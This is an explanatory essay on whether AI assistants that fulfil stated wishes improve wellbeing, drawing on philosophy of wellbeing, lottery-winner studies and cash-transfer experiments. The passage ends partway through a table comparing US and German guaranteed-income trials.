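# Would an AI that fulfils stated wishes leave people worse off?

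## What it means for a granted wish to leave someone worse off

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer or carry out requests made in ordinary language, such as drafting a letter, planning a trip or writing code. Companies build them largely to give people what they ask for. Whether people live better when they get what they ask for is a separate and much older question. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood traces one answer back to Plato's *Gorgias*, where the character Callicles recommends letting one's desires grow as large as they can and satisfying all of them, and Socrates argues against him. More recently, psychologists and economists have looked for evidence among lottery winners, recipients of cash grants and users of AI assistants.

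Suppose Marta has a job offer in a city four hours away, at a third more pay, and asks an assistant to write her acceptance letter. She does not know two things. Higher rent in the new city will use up the whole rise unless she gets a housing allowance, which the employer gives to anyone who asks. She will also be lonely there for years, because her sister and nearly all her friends live where she lives now. If she knew both facts and had a week to think about them, she would still go, but only with the allowance, because she wants to pay for her younger brother's studies and would put up with the loneliness for that. The assistant could write the letter she asked for. It could suggest a letter that asks for the allowance first, which is what she would want if she knew more. Or, if its only aim is that her own life should go well, it could advise her to stay where she is.

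The letter is Marta's stated want, which is what a person asks for or says they want, in their words at the time. Asking for the allowance is her informed preference, which is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick set a demanding standard for this knowledge in *The Methods of Ethics*, where he imagined a person with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having the thing desired. To meet it, Marta would have to know that there will be many silent February evenings and how one feels.

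The advice to stay serves her wellbeing, meaning how well her life is going for her. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes wellbeing from things like wealth, which are valuable only as a means to it. Nobody can observe wellbeing directly, so an assistant would in practice have to aim at measured wellbeing, which is a score, based on questions or records, for something like life satisfaction, mood, loneliness or mental health.

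Designers have more options than these. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) lists six things that an AI system's behaviour could track: a person's instructions; the intentions behind them; revealed preferences (those implied by the person's behaviour); informed preferences; the person's interest or wellbeing; and values (what the system morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society). Gabriel finds a problem with each of the first five. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold and got exactly that, which is a reason to follow intentions rather than instructions. But intentions can rest on false beliefs, people's choices can harm them, well-informed people can still want to hurt themselves or others, and theft can be in someone's interest without being permissible.

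In these terms, a stated want covers instructions and the intentions behind them, and measured wellbeing is a practical stand-in for interest. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough on their own, since a person may click on a link without gaining anything from it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and treats all preferences as evidence about a person's values, never as the target of alignment.

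### Theories of wellbeing

Suppose Marta gets the job, the allowance and the money for her brother, and feels little about any of them. Sidgwick called a wish like this a "Dead Sea apple", after a fruit that looks good on the tree and turns to ash when picked. Philosophers disagree about whether the granted wish has done her any good. Their disagreement follows Derek Parfit's 1984 division of theories of well-being into three families, which *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* describes as standard while arguing for a different classification.

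Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, the value of an experience depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. By this measure, Marta gains nothing from a success she does not enjoy, and the lonely evenings that came with it make her worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* traces hedonism's appeal to the thought that it is hard to see how anything could benefit people except to the extent that they enjoy it. Critics answer with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies pleasant illusions for life.

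Desire theorists hold that getting what one wants is good in itself, and better the more strongly one wants it. In the standard form of the theory, as Heathwood sets it out, a desire is fulfilled if the desired thing happens, even if the person feels nothing or never finds out. On this view, Marta has benefited even if she feels no joy. *Dead Sea Apples and Desire-Fulfillment Welfare Theories* (2011) treats verdicts like that as a reason to reject all desire-fulfillment theories. *Dead Sea Apple Cases of Disappointment* defends them by arguing that the person often had a single desire, both to have the job and to enjoy it, which getting the job alone did not fulfil. That seems right about the job, but it fits the brother's tuition less well, since Marta presumably wanted him to study whether or not it cheered her up.

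Desire theorists can still say that a granted wish left someone worse off. Heathwood gives the example of a man who craves a slice of cherry pie, unaware that he has become severely allergic to cherries. Heathwood argues that eating the pie is good in itself for the man but bad for him overall, because being ill frustrates a great many of his other desires.

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. On this view, a joyless job can still benefit Marta if she accomplishes something in it, but the distance from her friends counts as a loss. Critics find it élitist to tell people that something is good for them when they neither like nor want it. One reply is a hybrid theory, in which the goods on the list count only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy a desire. If the hybrid requires pleasure,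 Marta's joyless accomplishment does not benefit her.

The three camps disagree about the joyless job, but they can agree about the loneliness, because it is unpleasant, Marta would rather be without it, and the lists usually include friendship. A claim that a granted wish left someone worse off is therefore better supported when it rests on losses like this than when it rests only on a missing thrill.

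### Measures and the standard deviation unit

Researchers who want numbers have to ask people questions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommends question wordings to national statistics offices. The examples below follow its *Core and extended survey modules* (2025).

| Measure | What people report | Period | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied they are with life as a whole | "These days" | 0 to 10 |
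| Affect | How much of the time they felt happy, calm, worried, sad and so on | Yesterday | 0 to 10 per feeling; average good feelings minus average bad ones gives a balance from −10 to +10 |
| PHQ-4 (symptoms of depression and anxiety) | How often four problems bothered them | Past two weeks | 0 to 12; 6 to 8 is moderate, 9 or more severe |
| WHO-5 (positive mental health) | How often they felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested | Past two weeks | 0 to 100; under 50 is low |

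Life satisfaction is a judgement about one's life, and the question is meant to exclude passing mood. Affect is how good or bad a person feels from moment to moment or over recent days. The affect questions cover yesterday even if it was an unusual day, so the OECD advises against using them in surveys of fewer than 2,000 people. Mental health scales detect feelings that persist. These measures can give different results for the same person. Marta might think of her brother and rate her life at 8, but also report that she was sad for most of yesterday.

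Choosing a measure of wellbeing also means leaning towards a theory of it. Affect scores measure roughly what hedonists care about. *Life satisfaction theories* argues that anyone who thinks wellbeing consists in life satisfaction has in effect adopted a desire theory, about desires for one's life as a whole, even though life satisfaction looks like a more neutral measure.

The answers also depend somewhat on how researchers collect them. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) notes that people give higher ratings over the phone than face to face, and warns against asking about income just before asking about life satisfaction. These effects matter less when a study surveys two groups the same way and compares them.

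Because the scales differ, many studies report effects in standard deviation (SD) units, which are the change divided by the typical spread of answers among people. If five people rate their lives at 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, the average is 7, and the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 0, 1 and 9. Those average 4, and the square root of 4 gives a standard deviation of 2 points. A granted wish that adds half a point then has an effect of 0.25 SD. If answers follow a bell curve, that gain moves someone from the middle of the group to above about 60% of it, and a gain of 0.1 SD moves them above about 54%. The unit depends on the group, so where the standard deviation is only 1 point, the same half point is 0.5 SD.

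### Four comparisons inside "worse off"

Suppose the assistant simply wrote the letter, without mentioning an allowance. Marta rated her life at 7 before she moved and expected it to be an 8 a year later, but she now rates it at 6. Her old firm closed that spring, which nobody could have known when she asked, and had she stayed she would be at 5.5. Had the assistant mentioned the allowance, she would worry less about rent and be at 6.5. So she is a point worse off than before, two points worse off than she expected, and half a point worse off than she would be with a different kind of help, but at the same time half a point better off than she would be without the wish.

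Most philosophers who write about harm start by comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Carlson (2018) gives the standard formulation, that an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. On this account the letter did not harm Marta, although her life got worse. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, defends a contrastive version, in which harm is always relative to some alternative. This version suits the present question well, because the letter harmed her compared with a better letter and benefited her compared with no letter. An event can also harm someone in one respect only. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* gives the case of a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The twisted ankle is a harm even if the goal and the bonus leave her better off overall, and Marta's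 loneliness could be a harm of that sort.

Each comparison needs its own kind of evidence. Surveying the same people before and after a windfall measures change over time, but that change includes the effects of everything else that happened to them that year. An experiment that assigns the money at random lets researchers estimate how recipients would have fared without it. Measuring the gap between hope and result requires predictions made before the event. Finding out whether different help would have done more good requires testing two kinds of help against each other.

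"No better" is also a weaker finding than "worse". Suppose an experiment finds that a granted wish changed life satisfaction by an average of 0.0 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.1. The wish did little on average, and a large average harm is very unlikely. If the margin were 0.5, the result would be consistent with a large average gain or loss, and researchers could conclude almost nothing from it. An average of zero also doesn't mean that nobody's life changed, since some people's gains can cancel other people's losses.

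### The argument under test

People who worry about wish-granting assistants often have something like this in mind:

1. Getting what one wants often fails to raise one's wellbeing.
2. AI assistants give people what they want.
3. AI assistants should serve people's wellbeing.
4. So AI assistants should not simply grant wishes.

"Want" has to mean the same thing in the first two lines. Evidence that people gain little from what they ask for counts against an assistant that follows stated wants, but much less against one that follows informed preferences, because people might not have wanted those things if they had known how little they would gain.

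It is also unclear how far assistants simply give people what they want. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Amanda Askell and Carlsmith write that helpfulness does not mean "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user", and they ask Claude to care about people's deeper interests. They also concede that Claude's behaviour might not always match these aims. Testing this premise therefore requires evidence of how assistants behave with real users, as well as what their developers intend.

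The claim that assistants should serve wellbeing is a moral one, and Marta's case is a problem for it. She would knowingly accept a lonelier life for her brother's sake, and it is far from obvious that an assistant should steer her away from that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications by itself. Someone can believe that Marta is mistaken about her own good and also that nobody should interfere.

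Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because granting wishes might often fail and still do better than anything else an assistant could do. The argument also requires that some other policy would raise wellbeing more. Testing this would mean comparing different kinds of help, and that is the comparison for which evidence is hardest to get. An assistant that second-guesses people will sometimes guess wrong. In the version of the story where Marta's old firm closes, for example, an assistant that talked her into staying would have left her half a point worse off.

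## What happens to lottery winners

A famous piece of evidence for the claim that getting what one wants often fails to raise one's wellbeing is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978). In it, the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared winners of the Illinois State Lottery with people from the same areas who had won nothing, and reported that the winners were no happier. Other researchers have cited the paper about 3,000 times, according to *Happy lottery winners and LT bias* (Kim and Oswald, 2020). Journalists cite it too. For example, The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* gives it as the reason to answer "No" to the question of whether a lottery can buy happiness.

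Rich people differ from poor people in schooling, health and much else, so comparing their happiness does not isolate the effect of money. Lotteries interest researchers because chance decides who wins among people who hold the same kind of ticket in the same draw. But people choose whether to buy tickets and how many to buy, which complicates most of the studies below.

### The 1978 study

Brickman and his colleagues interviewed 22 lottery winners, whose prizes ranged from $50,000 to $1 million, and 22 controls from the phone book. They also used earlier interviews with 29 people whom accidents had left paralysed. Everyone rated their present happiness on a scale from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00, the controls 3.82 and the accident victims 2.96. The accident victims were therefore about a point below the winners, although in a popular version of the story the two groups end up equally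 happy.

The winners were 0.18 points above the controls, which the paper treated as no difference. With 22 people in each group, however, the study could have missed a large difference. The paper gives a test statistic, F = 0.27. When a test compares two groups, the square root of F is the difference between them divided by its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. The square root of 0.27 is 0.52, so the standard error was 0.18 / 0.52, or about 0.35 points. A 95% interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about −0.5 to +0.9 points.

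The study could not show that winning the lottery has no effect on happiness. A big win might have made people half a point less happy or nearly a point happier, and nearly a point is about the gap between the controls and the accident victims. The margin of error is about 0.6 standard deviations.

People also rated how pleasant they found several everyday activities, such as eating breakfast or talking with a friend. Winners scored 3.33, against 3.82 for the controls. This statistically significant gap is the study's only real sign that winners had lost something. Brickman and his colleagues thought that ordinary pleasures seem less enjoyable in comparison with a huge win.

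Both results depend on the winners and controls being alike apart from the prize. Kim and Oswald point out that 32% of the winners had no educational qualifications, against 18% of the controls, and that the study did not adjust for such differences. They also suspect that the people who agreed to an interview were unrepresentative. The winners were asked about their happiness before the draw only after they had won.

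### Winners in the British household survey

The British Household Panel Survey interviewed the same people every year and asked about lottery wins. Gardner and Oswald (2006), in *Money and Mental Wellbeing*, used it to follow people before and after a win of at least £1,000. They measured strain with the General Health Questionnaire (GHQ), which has twelve questions on problems such as lost sleep, constant strain and loss of confidence. They scored it from 0 to 36, with higher scores for more strain. Healthy people typically score between 10 and 13.

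The study found 137 larger wins, with a median of just under £2,000. These winners' strain fell by 1.22 points from two years before the win to two years after it, while strain rose by 0.18 points among people with smaller wins and by 0.19 among people with none. The larger wins were therefore associated with an improvement of about 1.4 points relative to everyone else.

The improvement took a while to appear. In the year of the win, the winners' strain rose by about half a point more than other people's, although that estimate is very imprecise. Gardner and Oswald suggest that winning may be disruptive at first, or that people save the money and benefit when they spend it later.

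Still, £2,000 seems a small sum to improve someone's mental health two years later. If the money caused the improvement, we would expect people who won more to improve more, but Gardner and Oswald could not find this pattern among the 137 winners, which they attributed to the small sample. Life satisfaction answers changed in the same direction as the GHQ scores but were too noisy to be conclusive.

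Apouey and Clark (2013), in *Winning Big But Feeling No Better*, returned to the same survey with twelve rounds of data and 6,434 winners, most of whom had won very little (the average was about £245). They compared each person's years with and without a win, which removes any permanent difference between keen gamblers and everyone else. Larger prizes again went with better mental health, and also with higher life satisfaction. General health did not improve. Smokers who won more smoked more cigarettes, and people who won more went out for a drink more often, so the money may have done some harm as well as good.

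The British survey's closest measure of Brickman's everyday pleasures is a GHQ question that asks whether people have been able to enjoy their normal day-to-day activities. When Apouey and Clark analysed the twelve GHQ questions separately, they found significant improvements in happiness, concentration, sleep and feelings of strain, but no significant change in the enjoyment of normal activities. This result does not support Brickman's finding, but it does not refute it either, because the prizes were far smaller than those in Illinois.

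Another weakness of the British data is that they don't show how many tickets people bought. Someone who wins $1,000 after spending $1,000 on tickets is no richer, and the people who win most often tend to spend the most. Kim and Oswald argue that this hides some of the benefit of winning. Through a survey in Singapore, they asked 5,626 people, mostly aged between 50 and 70, about both their winnings and their spending. Those who played had spent an average of S$1,687 on tickets in the past year and won back S$353.

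Kim and Oswald found no relation between winnings and life satisfaction until they included spending in the analysis. People who had won more were then more satisfied. They call the improvement substantial, but their estimate for life satisfaction implies that a win ten times as large goes with a rise of only about 0.007 on a five-point scale. The estimate is only just statistically significant.

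In Germany, Oswald and Winkelmann found that winning raised people's satisfaction with their incomes and with their lives overall, according to Money (2019). Kim and Oswald mention a second German analysis, by Raschke, with less clear results.

### Swedish winners, 5 to 22 years later

The best evidence comes from Sweden, where Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. They had 3,362 observations, and the prizes came to $277 million after tax. (All Swedish amounts here are in 2011 dollars.)

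The researchers compared winners with people who had the same chance of winning. Some of the players subscribed to a monthly lottery called Kombi. For each Kombi player who won at least a million kronor (about $145,000), the researchers chose four others of the same sex and birth year who held the same number of tickets but did not win a large prize that month.

The rest had played Triss, a scratch card whose luckiest buyers draw their prize on a television show. The prize is either a lump sum of between $7,000 and $700,000 or a monthly income for 10 to 50 years. Lindqvist and colleagues compared lump-sum winners only with people who had drawn from the same set of prizes in the same year, and did much the same for the monthly prizes. Within each group, luck alone decided who got how much. This also removes the problem of heavy spending on tickets, because the Kombi players in a group held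 equally many tickets and the Triss players had all already won a place on the show.

Statistics Sweden, the national statistics office, sent the questionnaires in 2016. The covering letter did not mention lotteries, so that winners would not answer with their prize in mind. The response rate was 69%, and people who had won more were just as likely to reply. The researchers published their plan for the main analysis before they saw any answers, which kept them from trying many analyses and reporting the most striking one.

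The table gives the estimated effect of each $100,000 won. Multiplying an effect in SD units by the standard deviation of the answers converts it to points on the scale. For life satisfaction, the standard deviation was 1.93 points, so an effect of 0.037 SD is about 0.07 points.

| Measure | Scale | Effect of $100,000, in SD units | In scale points | 95% interval, in scale points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
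| Life satisfaction | 0 to 10 | 0.037 | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Happiness | 0 to 10 | 0.016 | 0.03 | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| Satisfaction with finances | 1 to 6 | 0.067 | 0.09 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| Mental health (GHQ, higher is better) | 12 to 48 | 0.013 | 0.07 | −0.10 to 0.23 |

The winners were more satisfied with their lives and their finances. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health are also positive, but small enough that the true effects could be zero. If the effect on life satisfaction grows in proportion to the prize, someone who wins $400,000 gains only about 0.3 points, enough to move from the middle of the group to above about 56% of it. Lindqvist and colleagues compare the effect of $100,000 with that of cutting 25 to 40 minutes from a daily commute.

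A one-off prize also looks smaller when spread over time. Lindqvist and colleagues calculated that $100,000 would pay for about $6,000 of extra income a year for 20 years. They then compared the effects of a $100,000 prize with the differences between Swedes whose ordinary incomes are $6,000 a year apart. The prize raised life satisfaction by about as much as the income comparison predicted, which suggests that richer Swedes are more satisfied largely because of their money. The effect on happiness and mental health was only about a third of what the comparison predicted, so most of the link between income and these two measures seems to come from something else, such as healthier people earning more.

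It is a little surprising that the prizes raised satisfaction more than happiness, since people's answers to the two questions were generally very similar (the correlation was 0.86). Lindqvist told the Swedish Institute for Social Research that happiness is probably closer to how people feel at the moment, whereas satisfaction may be more about having what they think they can demand of life. A hedonist would therefore be less impressed by these prizes than someone who thinks wellbeing is satisfaction with one's life.

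Most of the gain in life satisfaction seems to come from winners' finances. When the researchers held satisfaction with finances constant, the effect shrank by 73%. People who are content with life for other reasons may also rate their finances more generously, so this isn't proof. But satisfaction with health, friends, relatives, home and neighbourhood changed much less than satisfaction with money. Winners may also have enjoyed their spare time somewhat more, which would fit earlier records showing they cut back a little on work.

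The intervals also limit how much harm winning is likely to have done on average. The lower end for happiness is −0.02 points per $100,000, so even a $400,000 prize is unlikely to have lowered average happiness by more than about 0.08 points on the 0 to 10 scale. Brickman's interval included a loss of half a point on a scale half as long.

An average can hide a minority of winners whom the money ruined. Lindqvist and colleagues partly checked for this by estimating how prizes changed the share of people at or above each point on the scale. The share hardly changed at the low end. If winning had made many people miserable, more winners would have given low ratings. Rare disasters could still have been missed, because few people give very low ratings and the survey could not reach winners who had died by 2016.

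### The missing fade-out

In the Swedish data, the effect of winning on life satisfaction shows no sign of wearing off as people get used to having money, a process psychologists call hedonic adaptation. Among people who had won at least 11 years before the survey, $100,000 raised life satisfaction by 0.058 SD, compared with 0.037 SD for the whole sample. The estimate for happiness was also higher in this group, at 0.038 SD, although it was not quite statistically significant. Only the effect on satisfaction with finances shrank with time.

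The researchers surveyed each person only once, however, so they compared people who won long ago with people who won more recently. Luck determined the size of the prize but not the year someone played. If the earlier winners happened to get more out of money, that could conceal a real decline in the benefit of winning over time.

The survey also included nobody who had won in the previous five years, so its results can't show whether winners were overjoyed for a few months and then lost most of that feeling by the fifth year. But people did not get used to the money completely, because the effect on life satisfaction was still clearly above zero more than a decade later.

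### Why the estimates differ so much

Lindqvist and colleagues converted the earlier findings into the same unit, the effect of $100,000 in 2011 prices. The table includes two studies not yet discussed. Lindahl (2005) analysed the mental health of an earlier sample of Swedish winners. Kuhn and colleagues (2011) studied the Dutch Postcode Lottery, and their paper is better known for its findings on winners' neighbours.

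| Study | Winners | Average prize | Years since the win | Measure | Effect of $100,000 in SD units (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brickman and colleagues | 22 | $1,182,000 | – | Happiness | 0.01 (−0.04 to 0.06) |
| Lindahl | 626 | $5,600 | 0 to 12 | Mental health | 0.28 (0.04 to 0.52) |
| Gardner and Oswald | 137 | $8,800 | 2 | Mental health | 2.95 (0.90 to 5.01) |
| Apouey and Clark | 674 | $5,800 | 2 | Mental health | 1.30 (0.41 to 2.18) |
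| Kuhn and colleagues | 223 | $22,500 | 0.5 | Happiness | −0.11 (−0.54 to 0.31) |
| Lindqvist and colleagues | 2,585 | $106,000 | 5 to 22 | Happiness | 0.02 (−0.01 to 0.04) |
| Lindqvist and colleagues | 2,439 | $105,000 | 5 to 22 | Mental health | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |

Per $100,000 won, Brickman's result is almost the same as the modern Swedish one for happiness (0.014 against 0.016 before rounding). His winners won so much that a difference of 0.18 points is very small per $100,000. The comparison assumes that the tenth $100,000 does as much good as the first, which is doubtful. If it does less, the first $100,000 must have done more than the table suggests.

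The British estimates are much larger than the others. Taken literally, Gardner and Oswald's figure means that $100,000 would lift someone from the middle of the population to better mental health than 99.8% of it. The average prize was far smaller than that, so the figure comes from scaling up the effect of much smaller wins. The first few thousand pounds may well do more good than later ones, and the effect may be larger after two years than after ten, but the difference is probably too large for these explanations to account for all of it.

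Noise can account for much of the rest. Gardner and Oswald's estimate has a standard error of about 1.05 in the table's units, so no result below about 2.05 would have been statistically significant. If the true effect on mental health is 0.044, the highest value that fits the Swedish data, their study could have produced a significant result only by overestimating the effect by a factor of more than 45.

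Lindqvist and colleagues did the same calculation for Lindahl's study, which was more precise. If the true effect were 0.044, the study would have had only a 6.5% chance of producing a significant result. A significant result would exaggerate the effect by a factor of 6.7 on average and have the wrong sign 16% of the time. Even if a recent win had an effect of 0.31, more than twenty times the Swedish long-run estimate, Gardner and Oswald would have had only a 6% chance of detecting it, and Apouey and Clark an 11% chance.

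So the British studies are weak evidence that medium-sized wins help, and they don't reliably show how much. They give little reason to believe that the benefit takes two years to appear, because the early and late estimates are both so imprecise that the difference between them could easily be chance.

### Whether winners go broke

Many people believe that winners quickly lose everything. ABC News' *Jackpot! ... That's a Good Thing, Right?* reported that 70% of people who suddenly become wealthy squander the money within a few years, and credited the figure to the National Endowment for Financial Education (NEFE), an American non-profit. It also described William "Bud" Post, who won $16.2 million in Pennsylvania and called it the "lottery of death". All the businesses he put money into with his siblings failed, and a court convicted his brother of trying to kill him.

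NEFE has disowned the 70% figure. Its *Research Statistic on Financial Windfalls and Bankruptcy* explains that a participant is believed to have mentioned the number at a meeting of experts on life-changing events that NEFE held in 2001. NEFE never checked the number and has no research to back it. Fortune (2016) attributed another figure, that nearly a third of winners declare bankruptcy, to the Certified Financial Planner Board of Standards.

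Economists have since looked at bankruptcy records. In *The Ticket to Easy Street*, Hankins, Hoekstra and Skiba (2011) compared people who won between $50,000 and $150,000 in the Florida Lottery with people who won small prizes, and concluded that the larger prizes postponed bankruptcy without preventing it. According to their preliminary draft (2008), they searched court records for the names of 34,987 people who had won more than $600 in a game called Fantasy 5.

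Almost 2,000 of the winners were linked to a bankruptcy within five years, according to Skiba's university (Vanderbilt University, 2009). The draft puts the number at 1,934, or 5.5% of the sample. This rate is far below 70% or a third, and most of these people had not won much. It is still about twice the usual rate for adults in Florida, but frequent lottery players tend to have low incomes, and the winners were just as likely to go bankrupt before they won.

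Measuring the effect of the money requires comparing winners of large prizes with winners of small ones. In the first two years, people who won $50,000 to $150,000 filed for bankruptcy at half the rate of people who won under $10,000, a difference of 1.63 percentage points. In the next three years, they were 1.21 percentage points more likely to file. Over the whole five years, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

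Players who went bankrupt in the year before their win typically owed about $52,000 in unsecured debts, such as credit card bills. The median large prize, $65,000, would have covered that. Yet the large winners who later went bankrupt owed about as much as the small winners who did. On this measure, the prize left people neither better nor worse off after five years, though some had a couple of easier years first.

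Records from Sweden are more encouraging. Earlier studies by Lindqvist and colleagues found that winners spent their prizes slowly enough that the extra wealth was still detectable well over a decade later. Winners worked slightly less, and many put a large part of the money into financial assets, often choosing safe bonds over shares. Lindqvist and colleagues also cite interviews with American winners from the 1980s, in which Kaplan found no lavish spending sprees.

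The Florida and Swedish findings are compatible. The large majority of Florida winners did not go bankrupt, and bankruptcy records show little about how they spent their money. Lottery players and the help available to people in debt may also differ between Florida and Sweden.

These studies provide little evidence about people like Post. The Florida researchers left out everyone who won more than $150,000, and only eight of the Swedish prizes were above $1 million. Very large jackpots may be more dangerous, but stories about them don't show how often they end badly, since a winner who quietly pays off the mortgage rarely makes the news.

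### Money and a specific wish

Unlike most things people ask an assistant for, a lottery prize lets people choose which parts of their lives to change. Marta was offered a better-paid job four hours from her sister and friends. To get the extra money, she would have to move and accept the loneliness that came with it. Had she won $100,000 instead, she could have paid for her brother's studies and stayed where she was.

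The Swedish winners also spent their money over many years, so anyone who regretted an early purchase could still spend the rest of the prize differently. Moving to another city or having a child is much harder to do gradually or to undo. Winning also hardly affected how satisfied the Swedes were with their friends and relatives, whereas many specific wishes change those relationships. Evidence from lotteries could therefore make granted wishes look safer than they are.

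Evidence from lottery winners could also make granted wishes look less useful. Everyone who buys a ticket wants money, but buying one shows very little about what they need it for. Someone who asks for help with a particular problem, such as getting out of a bad job, has usually thought about what is wrong with their life. If they are right, solving that problem may do more for them than $100,000, which adds only 0.07 points to life satisfaction. But if they have misjudged the problem, they may end up with something they can't easily exchange for what they needed.

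## Cash grants and other windfalls, and their effects on other people

Lottery winners all chose to gamble, and the best evidence about them comes from Sweden, a rich country with a generous welfare state. Researchers have also run experiments that gave money to randomly chosen people. Some involved much poorer people, and several followed recipients from the first months, a period the Swedish survey did not cover.

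### Gifts of $10,000

Dwyer and Dunn (2022), in *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness*, studied 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from anonymous donors. The countries were Indonesia, Kenya, Brazil, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Can spending decisions impact wellbeing?*. Recipients had to spend the money within three months, and a control group of 100 people received nothing. Everyone rated their happiness monthly. After six months, the recipients were still happier than the control group, as Bendix reported in *Small study suggests money can buy happiness*.

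Poorer people gained the most. *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* reports that recipients in the lower-income countries gained three times as much as those in the richer ones, though the money detectably benefited households with incomes up to $123,000 a year. The benefit was smaller by the same amount for each doubling of recipients' income.

Dwyer and Dunn's "three times" is less certain than it sounds. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *Inequality, well-being, and the problem of the unknown reporting function*, point out that nobody knows how people turn feelings into numbers. Suppose a Kenyan and a Canadian become happier by the same amount. The Kenyan's rating rises from 4 to 6 on a ten-point scale. The Canadian's rises only from 8 to 8.5, because the Canadian thinks hardly anyone deserves a 9 or 10. The Kenyan's gain looks four times as large, although the real gains are equal. Kaiser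 and Oswald's instinct is still that Dwyer and Dunn are right. The finding that the money made people happier is safer, because it requires only that happier people tend to give higher ratings.

The recipients were also unusual. Pinker writes in *How Happy Can a Windfall Make You?* that they were English-speaking Twitter users, so the Kenyans and Indonesians were probably better off than most people in their countries.

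What people bought mattered too. UBC News' *Money buys happiness in different ways depending on where you live* (2025) reports that recipients in Canada, the US and the UK got more happiness from gifts and time-saving services, while those in Kenya and Indonesia valued spending on basic needs and financial stability, such as paying off a debt. Donations, experiences, education and personal care brought similar happiness everywhere. But recipients chose their own purchases, so those who paid off a debt may have differed in other ways from those who went on holiday.

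### Cash in poorer countries

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers* (McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen, 2022) combines 45 studies, covering 116,999 people, of money given by governments and charities in poor countries. After an average of two years, recipients' subjective wellbeing (mainly happiness and life satisfaction) was 0.13 SD higher than that of people who had received nothing (95% interval 0.09 to 0.18), and their mental health was 0.07 SD better. Because the review is so large, these averages are much more precise than most estimates in this field.

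An improvement of 0.13 SD moves someone from the middle of the group to above about 55% of it. That is modest for people who are often very poor. But many of the payments were small, and McGuire and colleagues found that larger payments did more good. Romero (2021) made a similar comparison that included rich countries, and found an average effect of 0.115 SD in low- and middle-income countries and 0.067 SD in high-income ones. Part of the gap is because poorer countries run more of the most effective kinds of programme, such as unconditional cash.

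*Paying for Happiness* (Kilburn, Handa and colleagues, 2018) studied 3,365 very poor households in a government cash programme in Malawi. The researchers randomly chose half of the village clusters to receive payments first. After a year of payments, the heads of recipient households were more satisfied with their lives and more likely to expect a better future. Neither food security nor higher spending explained the improvement by itself.

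The best-known Kenyan grants come from GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to poor households by mobile phone. Recipients had less stress and fewer symptoms of depression than control groups, according to *Systematic Review on the Impact of Various Types of Universal Basic Income*. In the first large trial, which Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro published in 2016, the grants raised happiness by 0.16 standard deviations and life satisfaction by 0.17.

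Small cash grants can make no difference. *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* describes an experiment with 1,070 working mothers in Kibera, a poor settlement in Nairobi. Some received cash for three weeks, some received services that saved them time, and the rest were a control group. By the last survey, wellbeing, stress and conflict at home had improved by 0.21 to 0.36 SD, but about as much in the control group as in the others. Without a control group, the researchers would have attributed to the cash a gain larger than the average in McGuire's review.

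*The impact of recipient choice on aid effectiveness* reports another Kenyan experiment, which tested whether people benefit more when they get the kind of help they want. People first stated how much cash they would accept in place of an aid programme of farming advice, farming supplies or poultry. The researchers then randomly gave each person either the programme or its cost in cash. People who received the option they valued more did not have discernibly higher wellbeing afterwards than those who received the other one. This experiment is more relevant to granted wishes than most cash experiments, because it compares two kinds of help instead of comparing help with no help. But if both options did roughly the same amount of good, choosing between them could not have mattered much, however well people knew their own needs.

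### Monthly payments in the United States and Germany

The experiments' results differ most on whether the gains last. Two recent trials paid people a similar amount every month for three years, with nearly opposite results.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) and *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) report on the American trial, which the research organisation OpenResearch ran in Texas and Illinois from late 2020 to 2023. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025; results updated in March 2026) reports on the German trial.

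| | United States | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipients and controls | 1,000 and 2,000 | 107 and 1,580 |
| Monthly payment | $1,000 (controls got $50) | €1,200 |
| Who took part | Low-income adults aged 21 to 40, in households of about three people on average | Adults aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had below-average incomes |
| Rise in household income | About 40% | 46% to 110% |
| Effect on mental health over the three years | At most about 0.03 SD better | 0.31 SD better (95% interval 0.16 to 0.45) |

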